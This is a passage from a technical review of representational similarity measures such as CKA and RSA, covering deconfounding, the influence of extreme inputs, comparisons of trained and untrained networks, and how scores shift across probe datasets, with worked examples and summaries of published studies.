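4. A Gram matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, but the remainder can. Set any negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale the result.
5. Compute CKA between the two adjusted remainders.

Deconfounded RSA uses tables of Euclidean distances instead of inner products, does not need step 4, and ends with Spearman's rank correlation. Both deconfounded measures are still invariant to rotation and uniform scaling.

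On the same 20 pictures, deconfounded CKA was 0.43 for the randomized pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the order one would expect. A rough calculation shows how the two sets of scores fit together. Suppose that $K^0$ accounts for the same share $s$ of the squared size of both networks' Gram matrices, and let $r$ be the cosine between the remainders. Ignoring step 4,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=s+(1-s)\,r$$

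For the randomized pair, a CKA of 0.99 and an $r$ of 0.43 imply that $s$ is about 0.98, so nearly all of the geometry in those networks came from the pixels. For the trained pair, a CKA of 0.95 and an $r$ of 0.72 imply that $s$ is about 0.82. The trained pair had a lower CKA because less of its geometry came from the pixels, even though the rest was more similar between the two networks than in the randomized pair.

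Deconfounding removes only the part of each Gram matrix that is proportional to $K^0$. It leaves a remainder for random ReLU layers because their arc-cosine kernel is a nonlinear function of the inner product. Two infinitely wide random ReLU layers have identical Gram matrices, so their remainders are also identical and their deconfounded CKA would be 1. The randomized ResNets scored 0.43, which suggests that random errors from their limited width made up much of the remainder.

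Cui and colleagues checked whether a straight-line fit was enough by adding squared and higher powers of the input similarities to the regression for a trained ResNet-18. The fit improved slightly in deep layers and barely at all elsewhere. Even a small improvement can matter, though, because deconfounded CKA depends only on what the regression leaves over. If the straight line explains 98% of a table, a curved term that explains another 1% accounts for half of the remainder.

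### Telling trained pairs from random pairs

In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues tested whether each measure could distinguish trained networks from random ones. They trained 50 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and compared each with the ImageNet network at each of eight blocks of two or three layers. They expected at least the early blocks to match, since both datasets contain natural pictures with similar edges and textures. For comparison, they scored pairs of random networks, made either by adding much larger noise to the ImageNet weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. They counted a trained pair as detected if it scored above the upper end of the 95% interval for random pairs.

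The table gives the proportion of trained pairs that each measure detected in the first six blocks, against the noise networks and then against the shuffled networks. No measure detected any pairs in blocks 7 or 8.

| Block | CKA | Deconfounded CKA | RSA | Deconfounded RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
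| 3 | 0 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.02 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Deconfounding helps most in blocks 3 and 4, where ordinary CKA distinguished none of the trained pairs from the noise networks and deconfounded CKA distinguished all of them. In block 3, ordinary CKA also distinguished every trained pair when the random networks had shuffled weights instead of noise, so the choice of random network can reverse the conclusion about the same trained networks.

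From block 5 onward, almost none of the similarity measures scored trained pairs above random pairs. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored well below both kinds of random pair, with or without deconfounding. Cui and colleagues suggest that the networks learn different high-level features because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes of objects. This is plausible, and the random-layer argument explains why the random pairs scored higher. Random networks are not trained to separate classes, so their representations still reflect the geometry of the pixels. They can therefore remain similar at depths where the trained networks have moved away from that geometry in different directions.

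The relationship between input similarity and representation similarity may also stop being linear in the deep blocks, since each nonlinear layer distorts it further. Cui and colleagues tried subtracting the Gram matrix of the previous layer instead of that of the inputs. With CKA, detection against shuffled networks rose from 0.04 to 0.78 in block 5, but detection against noise networks stayed at zero in block 5 and fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in block 4. This variant also removes the similarity that two networks already had one layer earlier, which may be what a researcher wanted to measure.

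Deconfounding made a larger difference when the probe dataset changed from one comparison to the next. Cui and colleagues trained copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text model, to judge sentence similarity in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They compared each copy with the original model on test sentences in its own language, expecting less similarity for languages further from English. They measured each language's closeness to English by how badly a trained classifier told the two apart. The rank correlation between closeness and similarity score was −0.23 for CKA and 0.72 for deconfounded CKA. Each correlation ranks only four languages, but the change of sign is hard to dismiss. In a parallel test with photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings, CKA already did fairly well, and deconfounding raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.75.

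Deconfounding CKA made little difference when the probe dataset stayed the same. Cui and colleagues compared 50 CIFAR-10 networks with the one that was most accurate on corrupted pictures, and tested whether networks with similar representations also had similar accuracy. The average rank correlation was 0.139 with CKA and 0.145 with deconfounded CKA. They accept that ordinary CKA can be meaningful for networks compared on a single dataset, and that in some neuroscience applications researchers should not remove the similarity of the stimuli. The similarity of the inputs should also be kept for artificial networks if the question is only whether two layers arrange the inputs alike. Deconfounding is appropriate for the narrower question of whether the networks have changed the arrangement of the inputs in the same way.

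### Comparing trained with untrained networks

Several studies have compared trained networks with untrained ones, and their results seem to conflict. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. The early layers of networks trained on different datasets were similar, while trained and untrained networks were much less similar. They concluded that these shared representations require training.

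This is consistent with the result for randomized ResNets, because Kornblith and colleagues mainly compared a trained network with an untrained one, while Cui and colleagues compared two random networks. Two untrained networks can closely resemble each other and still both differ from a trained network if training moves a representation away from the geometry of the pixels.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared networks trained on different tasks with each other and with untrained networks. They generated pictures of one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures in one of ten colors, and trained each network to report one of these properties. The properties varied independently, so the other two did not help with the task. They compared the networks' upper layers using RSA with correlation distance, for two image architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50.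 Networks trained on different tasks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other.

Hermann and Lampinen's other measurements explain why. They trained simple linear classifiers to identify each property from a layer's activations. In an untrained AlexNet, the classifiers identified all three properties well above chance. A second set of pictures showed large letters made up of small copies of another letter. From the last convolutional layer, a classifier could identify either letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training made the target property easier to identify and the others harder. A network trained on shape had therefore enhanced shape and suppressed color, and a network trained on color had done the reverse, while the untrained network still carried some information about both.

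The scores also depended on how hard the task was. Averaged over layers and architectures, the similarity score was 0.624 for two networks trained on shape, 0.619 for two untrained networks, and 0.408 for two networks trained on texture, the hardest property to read from an untrained network. Two networks can therefore learn the same task and still score lower than an untrained pair.

*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) reports the highest similarity between trained and untrained networks. Sharon and Dar trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), long after it had fitted its training images perfectly, and compared each layer with itself at different times. In the first layer, CKA with the untrained network was close to 1. Late in training, this layer was more similar to its random starting state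 than to its earlier state when the network made the fewest errors on new images. It was almost as similar to random networks with unrelated starting weights, so the similarity is not only due to the layer's own starting weights.

Sharon and Dar observed the return toward the random representation only in sufficiently wide convolutional networks trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight according to the size of recent gradients. When they effectively switched off the rescaling, the return disappeared. It was also absent with plain stochastic gradient descent, in ResNets at most about two-thirds of the standard width, and in vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. As with Adam, first-layer CKA stayed very high throughout training with stochastic gradient descent, but it followed a different course.

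The first layer can learn considerably and still have a near-perfect CKA score. Sharon and Dar also trained a linear classifier on the first layer at each stage and compared the classifiers' decisions over many points in input space. These decisions changed more during training than CKA did. Like CKA, they drifted back toward the untrained network's, but only temporarily, and by the end of training they could differ again. The random-layer argument may explain why the two measures differ. Many different sets of filters preserve the broad geometry of the pixels, so the filters can change considerably while the large entries of the Gram matrix, which dominate CKA, stay almost the same.

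The choice of layer explains much of the apparent disagreement. By Sharon and Dar's reading, even Kornblith and colleagues' ten-layer networks had a first-layer CKA slightly above 0.8 between trained and untrained versions, and the low values came from later layers. Hermann and Lampinen examined only upper layers and found moderate to low similarity between trained and untrained networks. They also used correlation distance, which ignores the overall size of an input's activations, while linear CKA is sensitive to it. Training length also matters, because the late return in Sharon and Dar's first layers would not appear in a network that stopped training when it first fitted its data.

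Sample size may explain some of the difference in level. Sharon and Dar computed CKA on batches of 512 pictures, far fewer than the number of values per picture in a convolutional first layer, and the formula they give does not include debiasing. This could have raised all their scores. It is less likely to have caused the rise late in training, since the number of pictures and the width of the layer stayed the same throughout.

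### Transformers and language models

Recent results for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are mixed. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a study of encoders that learn without labels, found that trained encoders aligned 30 to 100 times more strongly than their randomly initialized counterparts on both of its measures. For a score that cannot exceed 1, a factor of 30 means the untrained encoders scored at most about 0.03.

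The random-layer argument assumes wide layers and networks of the same design, so it does not rule out such a low score. Random errors accumulate over many layers, and architectures differ in how they transform the angles between inputs.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found the reverse in 14 language models given 800 problems. The average CKA between pairs was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for untrained versions. Inflation from layer width could produce this order even if the activations did not depend on the inputs. Qwen-2.5-3B, one of the models studied, has layers of 2,048 units, and Mistral-7B, another, has layers of 4,096. With 800 inputs, two independent sets of isotropic activations would have an ordinary CKA of about 0.72 at the smaller width and 0.84 at the larger. If untrained models spread their variance over more directions than trained ones, their baseline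 would be higher.

Nearest-neighbor overlap is a useful check because its baseline does not depend on width. It was 0.592 for untrained pairs and 0.435 for trained pairs. With ten neighbors and 800 problems, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01, so the overlap between untrained models must reflect something about the problems themselves. Shared wording is a likely cause. An untrained language model assigns each token a random vector, and random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. Two texts therefore get similar representations mainly if they share tokens.

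*Convergence Without Understanding* argues against a token-based explanation because CKA rose from 0.000 between the embedding layers, where the models first turn tokens into vectors, to 0.944 in middle layers. It attributes the increase to learned transformations, but the untrained models scored 0.864 without having learned any. The zero score could also have a technical cause. If the activations came from the last token of each problem and every prompt ended with the same token, all rows of embedding-layer activations would be identical, and centering would leave only zeros. In later layers, attention, which combines information from different tokens, would then bring in the problem's wording, with or without training.

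The study concludes that a substantial part of the similarity between trained models comes from architecture. The untrained score cannot measure that part directly, because subtracting it (0.864) from the trained score (0.612) would give a negative value for learned similarity. Training replaces some of the geometry that made the untrained models similar, so the total score can fall, as with the ResNets, even while the models share more of what they have learned.

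*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger reversal between Qwen2, which reads text from left to right, and the encoder of FLAN-T5, which uses the words on both sides of each position. CKA between their middle layers was 0.013 to 0.015 after training and 0.81 to 0.82 with random weights. Procrustes distance showed the same reversal. The study also tested whether related inputs formed clusters within each model's activations. With random weights, none of the 20 tests was significant, so the two untrained models arranged the inputs in very similar ways without detectably grouping related ones.

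## How a few extreme inputs can set the score

One or two inputs out of a thousand can determine almost the whole of a linear CKA score. If an input's activations are much larger than the others', it can outweigh all of them in both Gram matrices. The cause is visible in the form of CKA that Kornblith and colleagues derived, a sum over pairs of principal components:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

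Here $\lambda^X_i$ is the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th component, and $u^X_i$ lists the positions of the $n$ inputs along that component, scaled to length 1. When one component holds nearly all the variance in each layer, the score is approximately the squared cosine between those two components. A single input far from the rest creates such a component.

### One outlier in a thousand inputs

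Take two independent isotropic representations with 10 units each and 1,000 inputs. Their expected CKA is about 0.01, and a typical input lies about 3 units of distance from the average. Now place one input at distance 100 from the rest in both networks. The other inputs contribute about 1,000 to the sum of squares along each of the 10 directions, and the outlier adds $100^2=10{,}000$ along one of them. The score becomes

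$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{10{,}000^2}{11{,}000^2+9\cdot 1{,}000^2}=\frac{100}{130}\approx 0.77$$

An input that is extreme in both networks can raise the score even if it lies in a different direction in each, because rotation does not affect CKA. If the input is extreme in only one network, the denominator grows while the numerator changes little, so the score falls slightly. The table gives approximate expected scores for several such cases, with nearest neighbors chosen by Euclidean distance.

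| Pair of representations | Linear CKA | Debiased CKA | mKNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated, one outlier in one network only | 0.006 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated, the same outlier in both | 0.77 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated, the same two outliers, close together, in both | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identical, except for one outlier in one network | 0.28 | 0.58 | above 0.99 |

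Ordinary CKA therefore gives a higher score to two unrelated networks that share an outlier than to two networks that agree on 999 of 1,000 inputs. Debiased CKA corrects this for a single shared outlier because it removes the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each input is compared with itself, and most of the outlier's influence comes from that comparison. If two outliers are close together, their large inner product with each other is off the diagonal, so debiasing doesn't remove it.

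A direction can also dominate without any extreme inputs. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplicated units alone can push linear CKA toward zero for networks that compute the same function. Suppose two networks have the same 10 independent units, but one has 100 copies of the first unit and the other has 100 copies of the second. Their CKA is about 0.02, although each network contains every unit of the other. This happens because CKA weights directions by their variance, which also explains why it barely responded when Ding and colleagues deleted the smaller components of a BERT layer.

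### Moving part of a representation

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result about such changes. Start with a centered representation $X$ and make a copy. Leave a subset $S$ of the inputs in place, and move all the others in the copy by the same distance $c$ in the same direction. If $\rho$ is the share of inputs in $S$ and $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of $X$, then

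$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of }S\|^2}{\text{mean squared length of all rows}}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

When $c$ is very large, the copy's Gram matrix effectively depends only on which inputs moved. The limit therefore depends on how far apart the two groups already were in $X$, and not on the direction of the move. Separating a single input from the rest is the special case $\rho=1/n$. For an input of average length in the 10-unit example, the limit is about 0.003, even though the two representations agree on everything else.

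Davari and colleagues tested the result on 20,000 artificial points, half from one 1,000-dimensional cube and half from another beside it. They moved the second cube away from the first without changing the arrangement of points inside either. Linear CKA between the original and altered sets quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11.

They then took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and the moved activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for just one image also lowered CKA drastically, but only at a much greater distance. The test shows that CKA is sensitive to such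 shifts, but not how often trained networks differ in this way.

Scores can also be misleadingly high. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels, which it could only memorize, and with an untrained one. CKA between the early layers was relatively high in both comparisons. But the filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on those layers' outputs differed in how accurately they recognized the images. Their theorem does not cover this result. The geometry of the inputs, which early layers preserve even with random weights, is a more likely cause than outliers.

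### Changing the score while keeping the behavior

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce CKA scores chosen in advance. They started with a CIFAR-10 network with 85.9% accuracy and its CKA map, a grid of scores between every pair of its layers. They trained the network for 30 more epochs, penalizing differences between its outputs and the original network's, and between its CKA map and a target map. Whenever accuracy on held-out images fell by more than a set tolerance, the procedure reduced the weight of the penalty on map differences.

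Maximizing the similarity between all layers left accuracy at 85.5%, and minimizing it left accuracy at 85.4%. Networks also closely reproduced target maps that were pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 66.0% in the original network and between 65.5% and 66.0% in the three networks with maximized or minimized scores. However, minimizing similarity in a vision transformer reduced its accuracy from 88.7% to 85.2%.

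In the network trained for high similarity between all layers, the last hidden layer had moved part of one class far from everything else. The training objective did not specify this change, but it is the kind that the theorem describes. Ordinary training does not push networks toward a chosen CKA map, so although these networks show that similar behavior can coexist with very different scores, they do not show that it usually does. Davari and colleagues express a similar reservation and advise the most caution with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as downloaded ones.

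### Blocks of similar layers

Extreme inputs also affected scores in networks that nobody had manipulated. In 2021, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that CKA maps of very wide or deep networks contain large square blocks, in which many consecutive layers look almost identical and so might be redundant. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), they traced the blocks to a small group of inputs.

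Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets of many depths and widths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Patch Camelyon, a collection of tissue images, with ten random seeds for each design. They computed CKA between all layers on the full test set. Inside a block, the first principal component explained most of the variance, and this component was nearly the same from layer to layer. Most images had similar positions along the component, but a few were orders of magnitude further out than the median. They call these images dominant datapoints.

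The dominant images in each network looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one CIFAR-10 network and white backgrounds in another that had the same design but a different seed. Plain blue pictures activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white pictures had much less effect. The pattern was reversed in the second network.

Nguyen and colleagues then left out the 10% of test images furthest along the first component and recomputed the map. The block disappeared in all three of the 164-layer ResNet training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The networks had not changed, so the high similarity between those layers depended on the images removed.

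The blocks also explain low scores between networks trained from different seeds. Within one network, the same images dominate many layers and raise the scores between them. Different images dominate in each seed, so CKA between seeds is low inside the blocks even if the networks treat most other images alike. Nguyen and colleagues found both effects despite using debiased estimates, because their dominant images formed a group.

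The finding applies to networks that are large relative to their training data, and Nguyen and colleagues left language models for later work. Blocks don't seem necessary for good performance, since penalizing any first component that explained more than 20% of a layer's variance removed them without reducing accuracy. The penalty also made representations more similar across seeds.

### Very large activations in language models

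Extreme activations are common in language models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes outlier dimensions, which are units with extreme values for most inputs, from massive activations, which occur only for specific tokens. Centering removes the constant part of an outlier dimension, so only its variation between inputs affects CKA. Centering barely reduces a massive activation on one token.

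The extreme input is usually the token that marks the start of a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that this token's activation vector becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in the middle layers of several models. They proved that if its squared length is $M$ and the squared lengths of all other tokens sum to $R$, a single direction must hold at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length. When they removed one early layer's contribution to this token in Llama 3 8B, its vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and the activations did not collapse toward a single direction.

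*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the token's activations are also highly consistent across layers and inputs. Two models can therefore share an outlier if each row of the representation matrix is a token and the start marker is included, as in the worked example. Averaging over each text's tokens may not solve this, because the marker then contributes roughly the same large vector divided by the number of tokens. The main difference between texts could then be their length in both models.

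*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on CKA by comparing Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B on tokens from 200 texts. Scores between the middle layers averaged 0.98 and varied little between pairs of layers, though the smaller model solved 24% of the problems in a mathematics test and the larger solved 83%. In each model, the largest unit had an average activation about 50 times the median. After the researchers removed the 1% of units with the largest activations (20 in the smaller model and 25 in the larger), the best-matching layers lay closer to the same relative depth in both models, and CKA between the last layers was only 0.38. The effect of removing so few units discredits the high scores, although the gap in mathematical ability alone would not.

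The effect of these extreme dimensions depends on the model. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that they substantially raised the cosine similarity between the directions that encode negation in different languages in Gemma-3 4B and 12B, but that removing the largest dimension in Qwen and Llama models changed the similarity by at most 0.002. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The low value for Llama seems inconsistent with the spike that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed, unless the measurement left out the start marker.

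### Reducing the influence of extreme inputs

The most direct remedy is to remove the inputs with the largest activations and recompute the score. This also discards real information, because the network had learned its response to blue backgrounds. The researcher must choose how many inputs to remove, and should remove the same inputs for both networks.

Clipping keeps every input but shortens any row longer than a chosen cutoff. In the worked example, shortening the outlier from 100 to 10 brings CKA back to about 0.01. Clipping loses differences in length above the cutoff, and extreme inputs that point in the same direction may still affect the score as a group. Nguyen and colleagues still found traces of dominant images with a cosine kernel, which ignores length.

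Language models rescale each token's activations before each attention block, so a related option is to compute the score from the rescaled activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that this rescaling turns extreme tokens into bounded, nearly constant vectors, which should make them dominate the score less. However, the score then describes the next block's input instead of the unscaled activations.

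Removing large units can also do harm, because units that distort a similarity score can still matter to the network. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate the larger one's activations and word predictions. When they excluded the largest units from the comparison of activations, the smaller model's final mathematics score was 45% instead of 56%.

Procrustes distance reduces the problem without removing any data. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that in CKA, a component's influence grows with the square of its variance, while in a similarity score closely related to Procrustes distance, it grows only in proportion to the variance. That score would be about 0.54 instead of 0.77 for the unrelated pair with a shared outlier, and 0.71 instead of 0.28 for the nearly identical pair. The outlier still has far more influence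 than any other input.

Rank-based measures put a firm limit on that influence. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose the triplet similarity index. It is the share of triplets for which both networks agree on whether input $i$ is closer to $j$ or to $k$. Unrelated representations score about 0.5. If a share of the inputs changes, only triplets containing one of them can change, however far the inputs move. With 20 altered inputs out of 1,000, at least

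$$\frac{980\cdot979\cdot978}{1000\cdot999\cdot998}\approx0.94$$

of the triplets remain as they were. In tests that moved 2% of the inputs further and further away, the index stayed near this bound while CKA fell almost to zero.

The mutual nearest-neighbor score also fell almost to zero in those tests, which seems to contradict the table above. But Soares and colleagues chose neighbors by dot product. A very long vector has a large dot product with many inputs at once, so one outlier can become a neighbor of them all, which cannot happen with Euclidean distance.

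Both kinds of measure lose information about geometry. Nearest-neighbor overlap can stay at 1 when a whole cluster moves, and the triplet index can miss changes in scale. If two pairs of points are far apart, with a gap of 1 within one pair and 2 within the other, shrinking the second gap to 1 leaves the index at 1. A stricter version that compares distances between separate pairs drops to 1/3. Local measures can also need more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used up to 30,000 images per dataset for a version of CKA that emphasizes nearby inputs, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA, and still found slightly more variation between samples with the local version.

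A researcher who wants to keep linear CKA can report how the score changes as inputs are removed. In the example with one outlier, removing one input at a time would reveal it, because the score would drop from 0.77 to 0.01 without it. With two outliers, removing one would only lower the score from 0.89 to 0.77, so the researcher needs to remove the inputs with the largest activations in groups, such as the top 1%, 5% and 10% in either network. Random subsets are less useful because a random 90% of the inputs has a 90% chance of including any given outlier. A large drop means that the score depends on a few inputs, but not whether those inputs belong in the comparison.

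## How scores change from one natural dataset to another

Removing a few extreme inputs can change a CKA score, and so can replacing one ordinary dataset with another, such as photographs of pets with satellite images. Whether a pair of networks gets the same score on both datasets is a separate question from whether several pairs keep the same ranking from most to least similar.

Scores can change while the ranking of network pairs stays the same, for example if every pair scores 0.3 lower on the second dataset. Shifts of only 0.01 can also reorder the pairs if all of them score between 0.90 and 0.92. A researcher who claims that networks with the same architecture are more alike than networks with different architectures needs only a stable ranking. But comparing a score of 0.8 from one article with a score of 0.6 from another requires stable scores, unless both articles used the same data.

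### Three networks that change order

Linear CKA weights each direction in a layer by its variance over the probe dataset, and that variance depends on how much the inputs differ in whatever the direction responds to. Suppose that network F has one unit for color and one for shape, network G has only the color unit, and network H has only the shape unit. If color and shape vary independently, with variances $v_c$ and $v_s$, then

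$$\mathrm{CKA}(F,G)=\frac{v_c}{\sqrt{v_c^2+v_s^2}},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(F,H)=\frac{v_s}{\sqrt{v_c^2+v_s^2}},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(G,H)=0$$

Flowers might differ more in color, with $v_c=4$ and $v_s=3$, and tools more in shape, with $v_c=3$ and $v_s=4$.

| Pair | CKA on flowers | CKA on tools |
|---|---|---|
| F and G | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F and H | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| G and H | 0 | 0 |

F is more similar to G than to H on flowers, but more similar to H on tools. The correlation between the two columns is still 0.88, because the pair G and H scores far below the other two pairs on both datasets. A high correlation can therefore come mostly from large gaps between pairs, even when pairs with similar scores change order.

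The example also shows that scores in the middle of the range are the most sensitive to the data. Doubling the variance of color relative to shape raises the score of F and G from 0.57 to 0.81, but it raises a score of 0.05 by only 0.05 and a score of 0.98 by about 0.01.

### 64 image networks on 23 datasets

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues examined both questions for 64 image networks. Thirty were supervised (trained to classify labeled images), 20 were self-supervised (trained on images without labels), and 14 were image-text networks (trained to match images with text). The 23 datasets included everyday objects, flowers, aircraft, satellite images, textures and medical images.

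1. Take up to 10,000 images from a dataset, record each network's activations in one layer at or near its output, and scale each image's activations to length 1.
2. Compute linear CKA for every pair of networks, which gives a list of 2,016 scores.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the lists from two datasets.
4. Repeat this for all 253 pairs of datasets.

The scaling in step 1 prevents an image from dominating the score because its activations are large. The correlation in step 3 measures whether pairs keep their relative positions. It doesn't change if every score on one dataset is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive constant, so it is not evidence that the scores themselves are stable.

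The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. Ciernik and colleagues describe the ordering of network pairs as largely consistent, but also conclude that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer" between datasets. These statements are compatible if the second refers to the scores themselves rather than their ranking.

Random sampling of images is unlikely to explain the differences between datasets. Ciernik and colleagues recomputed linear CKA for six of the networks on 500 random sets of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the scores were stable. Dataset size could have contributed, because they used up to 10,000 images per dataset and ordinary CKA has a higher baseline with fewer images. The effect is probably small, since with a participation ratio of 50, the baseline would be about 0.05 for 1,000 images and 0.005 for 10,000.

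Pairs with a very high or very low average score varied little across datasets, while pairs in the middle varied most. This is partly because CKA must lie between 0 and 1. To average 0.95, a pair must score high on nearly every dataset, whereas a pair that averages 0.5 could score 0.5 everywhere or alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. Scores in the middle are also the most sensitive to a change in variances, as with F and G. Ciernik and colleagues tested whether compression near the upper limit caused the pattern by applying two transformations that spread out high scores. The pattern became stronger, which fits the explanation based on variances, since the score of F and G would still be most sensitive in the middle of its range after either transformation.

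### Which networks keep their relative positions

The training objective affected the correlations most. Scores between self-supervised networks were the most consistent across datasets, and scores between supervised and image-text networks were the least consistent. Architecture made little difference, and scores between networks of similar size were only somewhat more consistent than scores between networks of different sizes.

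Because training objective, architecture and size tend to vary together in a collection of existing networks, Ciernik and colleagues also compared six networks with the rest, choosing a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of the three objectives. All six had their most consistent scores with the self-supervised group, even the supervised and image-text networks, whose scores were less consistent with their own groups.

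Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised and image-text training ties a network's features to particular categories, so the features generalize poorly to datasets without those categories. Self-supervised networks learn no explicit categories, so they may respond more uniformly to different kinds of images. Ciernik and colleagues also mention two alternative explanations: the layer they took from self-supervised networks may be further removed from the training task, and self-supervised training tasks are very diverse.

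The diversity of the tasks could raise the correlation for a purely statistical reason. Suppose that each pair's score is the sum of a fixed part and a deviation that is independent for each dataset, with standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_e$ across pairs. The correlation between two datasets is then

$$r=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With $\sigma_e=0.1$, the correlation would be 0.8 in a group whose fixed parts have a standard deviation of 0.2, but only 0.5 in a group where that standard deviation is 0.1. The scores change by the same amount in both groups, but the first group contains a wider range of similarities. Using six selected networks does not rule this out, because the self-supervised group they are compared with is just as diverse.

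How much each pair's similarity varies across datasets is more direct evidence, since it does not depend on the range of the group. Some self-supervised and some image-text pairs were relatively stable, and the more variable pairs were mainly supervised. Supervised networks had high similarity on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, but low similarity on ImageNet. The evidence that similarity between supervised networks depends more on the dataset is therefore stronger than the evidence that self-supervised pairs are more stable than image-text pairs.

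The group differences also depend partly on the similarity measure. Linear CKA scores were more consistent between image-text networks than between supervised networks. This order reversed with a version of CKA that emphasizes nearby images, although the training objective remained the most important factor.

In a smaller test of the effect of training data, Ciernik and colleagues compared four convolutional architectures, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365, a collection of scenes. Similarity scores between the scene-trained networks were more consistent from one dataset to another. They suggest that a narrower domain leaves fewer possible solutions, but with four networks, each correlation is computed from only six pairs.

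### Which datasets disagree

Similarity scores generally correlated more strongly between datasets of the same kind. Correlations were high among datasets covering many sorts of everyday objects, and between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both contain low-resolution images. FGVC Aircraft, a set of photographs, correlated poorly with almost every other dataset, as did the two medical datasets, Diabetic Retinopathy (images of the retina) and Patch Camelyon (the tissue images). For self-supervised networks, scores correlated well across most datasets, but Aircraft was still an exception.

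Ciernik and colleagues attribute the medical results to the unusual visual structure of the images, which also differs from one medical field to another. Differences in variance could explain this, as in the color and shape example. Networks trained on everyday photographs may have many directions that distinguish dogs from cars, and their activations will vary little along these directions when the images are all of retinas. Other directions can then account for most of the score, even if they contribute almost nothing to it on everyday photographs.

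Scores were sometimes more consistent across datasets of unfamiliar images. When supervised networks were compared with image-text networks, the correlations were higher and less variable among specialized and structured datasets, such as satellite images and textures, than among natural photographs. Ciernik and colleagues think both kinds of network may rely on more general features when images are unlike their training data.

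Similarity scores on ImageNet also disagreed somewhat with scores on other datasets, especially CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is inconvenient because researchers often use ImageNet as their probe dataset. One possible cause is that 37 of the 64 networks had trained on ImageNet's 1,000-class version, and Ciernik and colleagues computed similarity on each dataset's training images. Many networks had therefore already learned to classify or encode the ImageNet images, but not the flower or satellite images.

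### Similarity and accuracy gaps

The dataset also affects whether similar networks perform similarly. For each dataset, Ciernik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and measured its accuracy on separate images. Across pairs of networks, they then correlated the CKA score with the difference in accuracy. The correlation should be negative if similar networks perform similarly.

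The correlation was strongly negative on most single-domain natural datasets, such as those of flowers or pets. The only clear exception was SVHN, which contains house numbers. Results varied among datasets covering many domains, and correlations were consistently weak on specialized datasets. The negative correlation was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs of networks were both accurate and dissimilar, while the single-domain datasets had no such pairs.

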